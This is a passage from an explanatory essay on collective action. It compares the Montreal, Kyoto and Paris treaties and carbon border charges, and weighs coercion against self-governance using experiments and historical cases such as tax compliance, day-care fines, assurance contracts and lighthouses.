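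The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to pay the additional costs of compliance through a fund that has since provided more than 4 billion dollars. China and India, which had stayed out, joined after that agreement.

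Every country eventually joined the treaty, and together they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some cheating has occurred, but scientists can detect it by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported a rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

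The Montreal Protocol addressed an unusually easy problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites a 1988 American government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States 21 billion dollars. Even if no other country acted, the benefits to Americans would be about 1.4 trillion, mostly from avoiding skin cancer. In Olson's terms, the world was a privileged group, with at least one member willing to act alone. Sunstein also cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change would cost the United States 325 billion dollars and bring it benefits of 12 billion. These estimates depend on debatable assumptions about the distant future, but the contrast between the treaties is too large for those assumptions to explain fully.

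### Kyoto and Paris

| Treaty | Membership | What members agreed to | Pressure to join and comply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 198 parties | Eliminate listed chemicals by fixed dates | Trade restrictions on outsiders, payments to poorer members | Use of the chemicals down by about 99 per cent |
| Kyoto, 1997 | 192 parties, of which fewer than 40 had binding targets for 2008–12 | Rich countries to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels on average | A tougher target in the next period for those that missed | Most targets met, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels up by about half between 1990 and 2012 |
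| Paris, 2015 | 194 parties | Set and report their own targets | Publicity and diplomatic pressure | Slower growth in emissions, but no clear fall |

The Kyoto Protocol required large emissions cuts from a few countries and did not penalize countries that stayed out. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The treaty could then take effect only if Russia ratified it, which Russia did in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Canada was on course to exceed its emissions limit by a wide margin, but it withdrew and so avoided the penalty for doing so.

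Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in a 2016 study that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, although nine had to buy credits from elsewhere. This compliance overstates the treaty's success, because emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed with their industries in the early 1990s, before the treaty existed, and fast-growing economies such as China had no targets.

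The Paris Agreement went to the other extreme. It lets each government choose its own target and, as an Al Jazeera article reprinted in the Dominican Republic Post's *Ten years of the Paris Agreement* (2026) explains, doesn't force anyone to meet it. Nearly every country joined, as Barrett's theory would suggest for a treaty that demands so little. The United States, the second-largest emitter, is the only country to have left, and it has done so twice. Its latest withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the country is also due to leave the underlying United Nations climate convention in 2027.

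Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year from 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the latest United Nations emissions report. The warming expected by 2100 under existing policies has fallen from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C, according to an estimate reported by Al Jazeera. Some of this improvement would have happened without the treaty, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper, partly because of government policies. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but getting back to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 with the smallest possible overshoot would take a cut of 45 per cent.

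The United Nations climate talks also decide by consensus, a version of the old American unanimity rule. In November 2026 the annual summit, held in Antalya, ended without its main agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text without clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, while European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group had blocked any language on fossil fuels. About 80 countries bypassed the deadlock on one subject by signing a separate pledge to get 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

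### Which parts of Montreal could others copy?

A treaty designer can copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, payments, extra time for poorer countries and threshold for taking effect. Its targets, which members can tighten later, are also worth copying. The protocol began with a cut that governments were ready to accept, and they made it much stricter as they learned more about the damage and the alternatives.

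Nobody can arrange for a problem to have only a few large producers, or for the most powerful country to gain by acting alone. The availability of substitutes, however, depends on policy as well as luck. Chemical companies had already done some research on alternatives to CFCs, but they had little reason to sell a more expensive product until the treaty restricted CFCs and created a market for the alternatives. Subsidies and carbon prices can also create a market for clean energy, though replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and furnaces is a far larger job than replacing CFCs.

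The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would also be hard to copy for carbon. Members could refuse to trade a small set of goods with non-members at little cost to themselves. But almost everything takes energy to make, so a similar ban for carbon would stop most trade with non-members.

### Are people more willing than their governments?

Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). They asked people whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, and another 6 per cent said they would give less. But on average people thought only 43 per cent of people in their country would give 1 per cent.

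That gap matters if many people are conditional cooperators, because they may hold back when they wrongly believe that others would do the same. Correcting that belief could then raise support, although the German study of climate strikes found that expecting a higher turnout made people less likely to go.

People can say yes in a survey without paying anything, so the share who would actually pay is probably lower than 69 per cent. In *Homo cooperans*, two-thirds gave up real money, which makes the figure more believable, but they did so only once. Votes on actual policies have been mixed. Voters in Washington State rejected a charge on carbon in 2016 and 2018, then voted by a wide margin in 2024 to keep a scheme that made large polluters buy permits.

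Willing citizens could still change what their governments do. In the ten-country example, a cut that costs 2.5 brings a benefit of 1 to the country that makes it and a total of 9 to the others. A government whose voters valued gains abroad one-sixth as much as gains at home would break even by cutting alone, and would not need a treaty.

### Climate clubs and border charges

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a treaty that penalises non-members. Members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions, such as 25 dollars a tonne, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no club that made more than minimal emissions cuts was stable without the tariff. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to attract most regions when the carbon price was 25 dollars, but even a 10 per cent tariff left many outside when it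 was 100 dollars. The model assumes that non-members don't retaliate with tariffs.

No such club exists. Several dozen governments belong to a "Climate Club" launched at Germany's initiative, but they use it to discuss industrial policy and don't penalise outsiders.

The nearest thing to Nordhaus's tariff is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026). Importers pay for the emissions from making steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Iceland and Norway will apply it from January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028. The Council and Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally (Reuters,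 *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026).

The EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home from what the importer owes, and its new rules explicitly recognise Turkey's emissions trading scheme, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026). This gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If the EU price is 75 euros a tonne and a foreign government charges its steelmakers 30, the importer owes 45 and the foreign government keeps the 30.

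But the charge is a much weaker incentive than a tariff on all imports. Suppose a country sells the EU goods worth 100 billion euros a year, including 3 million tonnes of steel, and that making each tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 75 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge on the steel would be 450 million euros. A uniform 5 per cent tariff on all the goods would be 5 billion euros.

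India, South Africa and other developing countries object that the EU imposed its carbon border charge without their agreement and that it will hold back their industries (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2025). Exporters may be able to avoid much of the charge without cutting emissions, by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

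## Is the cure coercion or institutional design?

The cure is usually both coercion and institutional design, and part of the disagreement is about what to call the same arrangement. In experiments, groups have done best when members could talk, chose their own penalties and seldom needed to use them. A fine that people regard as a price, or that is rarely enforced, can work worse than no fine. Some projects can go ahead without punishing people who stay out, but even these often rely on a state to enforce contracts or collect money.

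### What each side proposes

Hardin's remedy for the tragedy of the commons was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He pointed out that nobody tries to stop bank robbers merely by appealing to their sense of responsibility. Some of the coercion he had in mind was much milder than prison, such as parking meters, which let drivers stay all day but make it increasingly expensive. He also argued that people became freer when they agreed to laws against robbery, because they could then pursue other goals.

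Olson thought that large groups needed either coercion or selective incentives. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) argued that users can often design and enforce rules themselves. She was objecting to policy textbooks, which had concluded from theories like Olson's that people cannot solve collective action problems unless an outsider enforces the rules. But she didn't think goodwill was enough. In every self-organised system she knew of that had lasted for generations, members put effort into watching and punishing one another.

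Taylor argued that small communities could do this without any state. But in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, Jane Mansbridge (2014) argued from Ostrom's own cases that local self-government works best when a state supports it.

### Four tests for coercion

In Törbel, an official fines anyone who sends too many cows up the mountain. Hardin could have called this mutual coercion, and Ostrom called it self-government. One can avoid arguing over the label by asking whether people may decline to join, whether they may leave, whether they have a say in the rules, and what happens if they don't contribute.

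| Arrangement | Can people decline to join? | Can they leave? | Do they have a say in the rules? | What happens to those who don't contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National tax | Not if they live or earn there | Usually only by emigrating | One vote among millions | Fines, loss of property or prison |
| Village fine for overgrazing | Newcomers can, but people born there grow up under it | Yes, by giving up their grazing rights | A vote in the village assembly | A small fine, then larger ones |
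| Loss of reputation | Yes, by dealing with other people | Yes, but a bad name may follow them | Rarely | Others refuse to deal with them |
| Conditional pledge | Yes | Often, until enough people have pledged | They can take or leave the terms | Nothing, unless they break a pledge that has become binding |

The tax is coercive even in a democracy, since people who voted against it still have to pay. The pledge is voluntary. The village fine could be either, depending on how hard it is to leave. A herder who can easily sell up and move can escape the fine, but for one whose house, land and relatives are all in the village, it is nearly as coercive as the tax.

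Informal penalties can be harsher than formal ones. A trader whom everyone shuns may lose his living without a hearing, while a villager fined for breaking a rule may lose a few pennies and keep his neighbours' respect.

These tests show how to classify an arrangement, but not how well it works. People still disagree about whether penalties help without an agreement, who should impose them, and whether they destroy the goodwill a group already has.

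### Talk, fines or both?

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with groups of eight. In each round, players divided their tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared resource, which paid less per token the more the group put in.

The group did best if it put 36 tokens into the resource. If each player looked after only themselves, the group would put in 64 and get about 40 per cent of the possible gain from the resource. The table gives Ostrom's later summary of the results for players who had 25 tokens each.

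| What players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% |
| Fine one another | 39% | Little or no improvement |
| Talk before each round | 62% | 62% |
| Talk once, then use fines the experimenters had set | 85% | 69% |
| Talk once, then use fines the group had chosen | 93% | 90% |

The players talked in groups of eight, in one room. Nothing forced them to keep the promises they made, and the software didn't reveal who had broken one. They still broke their agreements in only 13 per cent of decisions. When players could tell from the totals that somebody had cheated, they complained to the whole group, in one case that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon".

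Fines alone increased the group's earnings from the resource, but players spent the gains on punishing one another. Fines worked much better after players agreed on what counted as cheating. Groups that set their own fines rarely had to use them, so they lost only about 3 points to the cost of fining, compared with 16 in groups whose fines the experimenters set.

The last row needs caution because it covers only four groups. Two other groups had the same opportunity but failed to agree on fines, and they reached 56 per cent. The four successful groups may simply have been better at agreeing. All six had also played earlier versions of the game.

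*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking also worked better than fines in a later experiment at Arizona State and Indiana universities, in which players harvested tokens in a computerised landscape.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom described a similar comparison among Colombian villagers, who played a game in which they chose how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. In five villages, people could talk between rounds. In five others, the experimenters set a limit on harvesting, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone caught exceeding it. The villagers with the official limit harvested more than those who could talk. This is good evidence against rules that officials barely enforce, which are common in poor rural areas, but it doesn't show that talking would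 work better than a well-enforced rule.

Studies of real forests also suggest that enforcement matters more than official status. Ostrom cited a comparison of 163 forests that found no difference in density between legally protected forests and others. In another study, of 178 groups of forest users, the groups that monitored more tended to have denser forests.

### Who should hold the power to punish?

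People sometimes choose to give up the power to punish. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players transfer this power to other group members. Ordinary peer punishment failed to stop free riding, but groups that could transfer power kept cooperating. People who contributed but didn't want to punish gave their power to members who would use it for the group. This resembles Hobbes's account of how people can create a sovereign by agreeing to hand their power to someone who will keep the peace.

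In a study of 1,543 farmers from 50 Ugandan cooperatives, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested whether it matters how an enforcer is chosen. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) describes their public goods game, in which a single monitor could punish free riders. Farmers gave more when the researchers picked a monitor at random than when there was no monitor. They gave even more when they had elected the monitor by secret ballot, although elected monitors had no extra powers.

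The elected monitors were more often male, locally born, richer and better educated, so their personal standing may explain some of the difference. The farmers were also used to working together. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, explains that their cooperatives came out of an American-funded project that had organised about 60,000 small farmers. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, combined the game with data from the cooperatives and again concluded that an authority's effect depends on the political process behind it.

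Elections don't always increase cooperation. Baldwin and Mvukiyehe (2015), in *Elections and Collective Action*, found that people contributed less to public goods in Liberian communities that began electing their clan chiefs after the civil wars. Voting may make a new post more legitimate but weaken the legitimacy of one that people already respected by custom.

An elected leader can also exploit a minority. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon had groups elect someone to decide how much each member would contribute to a public good. Groups mostly chose public-spirited leaders, replaced those who didn't require full contributions, and provided the good in full. But in some groups, a bare majority kept its own money and made the others pay. Hardin's formula would allow this because it requires only a majority's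 agreement.

How enforcers are paid matters too. The review *Punishment* describes another experiment in Liberia, in which leaders' penalties increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee rather than a profit from each penalty. In Törbel, however, the official kept half of every fine, and the system lasted for centuries. The difference may be that anyone in Törbel could count the cows, so an official who fined people unjustly would have been easy to catch.

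Central enforcement has no general advantage over peer enforcement. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which penalties from peers worked better than those from a central authority, and other research in which an elected authority did better than peers. Good information also matters. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, players had unreliable information about what others gave. Allowing only one player to punish stopped the punishment of generous players but did not increase cooperation.

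### Why people pay their taxes

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi described tax payment as "quasi-voluntary compliance", which combines consent and coercion. People choose to pay when they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and expect other taxpayers to pay too, but the government can punish those who don't pay. In her account, punishment works partly by reassuring conditional cooperators that they won't be the only ones paying.

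Fear of punishment often seems too weak to explain why people pay their taxes. Suppose someone could save 1,000 euros in tax by hiding income, the authorities audit one such person in 50, and anyone they catch owes the tax plus an equal fine. Cheating would save 1,000 euros and cost 40 on average.

Most people cannot hide most of their income. The United States tax authority estimates that Americans fail to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports. Much of the tax that people seem to pay willingly is therefore paid because they have little opportunity to cheat.

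Britain's poll tax suggests that people evade a tax more when they think it is unfair. In 1990 the government replaced a local property tax in England and Wales with a flat charge on nearly every adult, so that rich and poor in the same district owed the same amount. Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Torsten Persson found that evasion rose from about 3 per cent to more than 10. A tax based on property returned in 1993, but evasion took years to fall, as one would expect if people had got used to seeing their neighbours not pay. Evasion also rose because the poll tax was harder to collect and many people struggled to afford it.

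A church tax in Bavaria shows more directly what people pay when nobody forces them to. The Protestant church there had never enforced the tax, yet a 2016 study by Nadja Dwenger, Henrik Kleven, Imran Rasul and Johannes Rincke found that about one in five people paid at least what they owed. Letters warning of possible audits increased payments, and the researchers found no sign that the threat weakened people's sense of duty. Some people did pay out of duty, but most would underpay a government that relied on duty alone.

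### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties have destroyed goodwill in other settings. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents kept staff waiting by collecting their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under 3 dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled at those centres over time but hardly changed at the four without a fine. When the six centres later dropped the fine, parents went on arriving late as often as they had while paying it.

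Suppose a parent values being late at 20 shekels but would feel 25 shekels' worth of guilt about it. The parent arrives on time. If a fine of 10 shekels makes lateness feel like a service that parents can buy, the guilt disappears and the parent comes late. If the centre then drops the fine, the parent will keep coming late unless the guilt returns. A fine of 30 shekels would have kept the parent on time even without guilt, so the study is a warning against small fines more than against fines in general.

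The economist Samuel Bowles argues that the effects of incentives and moral motives don't simply add together, because people respond to what they think a penalty means as well as to its size. They may take it as a sign that whoever imposed it distrusts or wants to control them, or that they are in a market, where it is acceptable to think only of themselves.

Bowles contrasts Haifa with Ireland, where in 2002 the government put a tax of 15 cents on each plastic shopping bag and bag use fell by more than 90 per cent. A public campaign against litter had come first, and Bowles thinks it let shoppers see the tax as a reminder of a duty they already accepted. This is plausible, but it is hard to rule out a simpler explanation, that 15 cents was a lot for a flimsy bag and shoppers could easily bring their own.

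Later evidence suggests that the Haifa result is far from universal. Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that incentives often weakened people's moral motives but sometimes strengthened them. Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler sent letters to people suspected of not paying Austria's television licence fee. A threat of enforcement made the letter more effective, while moral appeals and information about how many others paid added nothing on average. These people may have had little goodwill to lose, whereas many of the parents in Haifa already arrived on time without a fine.

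### Pledges that bind only if enough people join

An assurance contract is meant to work without penalties for people who don't join. Each person promises to pay if enough others promise too, and owes nothing otherwise. Suppose a footbridge costs 6,000 euros and is worth 150 euros to each of 100 households. The organisers ask each household to pledge 100 euros, and will collect the money only if at least 60 sign. They will keep any surplus for repairs.

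| Other households that pledge | Gain from pledging (euros) | Gain from not pledging (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 50 | 150 |

The contract removes the fear of paying for a bridge that never gets built. It doesn't remove the temptation to free ride, because a household that expects 60 others to sign does better by staying out. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will sign, since a household gains nothing by signing alone.

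The organisers could instead ask all 100 households for 60 euros each and cancel the project if anyone refuses. No household could free ride, and signing could never leave a household worse off. But a single household that values the bridge at 50 euros, or is in a bad mood, can stop the project. This is a version of the problem Mailath and Postlewaite studied, in which people have private information and the right to refuse.

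The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract" in 1998 to get people to sign first. If too few people sign, the organiser pays those who did a bonus of, say, 5 euros. When all 100 households have to sign, each does better by signing, whatever the others do, because it gains 90 euros if the bridge goes ahead and 5 if another household refuses.

When only 60 households need to sign, the bonus still makes signing worthwhile for a household if fewer than 60 others sign. But households that expect 60 others to sign still prefer to stay out, so the project may fail if they cannot tell who else will sign.

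The organiser takes on the risk. If only 50 households sign, the organiser pays them 250 euros in total and the bridge isn't built. People who don't want the bridge may sign hoping to collect the bonus. In a 2021 laboratory study, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found that bonuses for early pledges made projects more likely to reach their targets, but few real projects have used the idea.

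Ordinary assurance contracts are common. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter charges backers only if a project reaches its target, and about four in ten projects do. But most backers get a product in return, such as a game or a gadget, so they have a selective incentive to pay. These projects are therefore weak evidence of whether people would fund street lighting in the same way.

Pledges to do something are harder to enforce than pledges to pay. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 it counted only about 6,000 movers. A card payment that a company collects automatically is more reliable, though backers and organisers still depend on courts if somebody disappears with the money.

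### Who paid for the lighthouses?

Economists from John Stuart Mill to Paul Samuelson used the lighthouse as an example of a service that government has to provide, because a lighthouse keeper cannot charge a passing ship. In *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974), Ronald Coase objected that none of them had looked at how lighthouses were run. In 1820, private owners ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales, and Trinity House, the official body for pilots and navigation, ran the other 24. Private builders had put up 34 of the 46, including many of those that Trinity House ran.

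The lighthouse owners made money by charging tolls at ports. Agents, often customs officials, worked out which lights a ship had passed and charged the shipowner according to the ship's size. A captain who wanted to use an English port therefore could not refuse to pay, but one who sailed past without stopping at one used the lights for free.

David Van Zandt replied in 1993 that the government had done much more than protect the owners' property. It gave them the exclusive right to run a light in a particular place. It also set the toll and made ships pay it. By the four tests, the toll was close to a tax on using a port. Coase had described this system himself, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to call it private. Coase's history shows that private firms can build and run lighthouses, but not that shipowners paid for them voluntarily.

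Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso offered a better example in *The Lightship in Economics*. In 1731 two businessmen anchored a ship with lights at the Nore, in the Thames estuary. According to Candela and Geloso, the ship made a profit without government help in collecting payments, until Trinity House, which saw it as a rival, got control of it. If they are right, some shipowners would pay for a light voluntarily. But the ship was independent too briefly to show whether they would have kept paying.

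### The state in the background

Mansbridge lists four things a state can do for people who govern a shared resource. It can threaten to impose a solution if they don't agree on one, supply information that all sides trust, give them a place to negotiate enforceable agreements, and help monitor compliance and punish violations.

California's government did all four in the Raymond Basin near Los Angeles, one of the successes Ostrom studied. Cities and companies there were pumping out groundwater faster than rain replaced it. In 1937 Pasadena sued the other users. The court asked a state agency to find out how much water the basin could safely supply, and the users then negotiated cuts, knowing that a judge might otherwise decide for them. All but one signed. In 1944 the court made the agreement binding on everyone, including the party that had refused, and appointed the agency to check how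 much each user pumped.

The users designed the solution, and it probably fitted their needs better than one a judge alone would have drawn up. But without the court, the one user that refused could have gone on pumping while the rest cut back. The Turkana raids show that people can sometimes enforce burdensome duties without such help, so Mansbridge's argument is stronger as a claim about what usually makes self-government easier than about what is always necessary.

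No state exists to do these jobs for the atmosphere. Mansbridge therefore argues that people need to build international institutions that can do them without losing the local knowledge and commitment that make smaller systems work. Governments had already built part of such a system with the Montreal Protocol.
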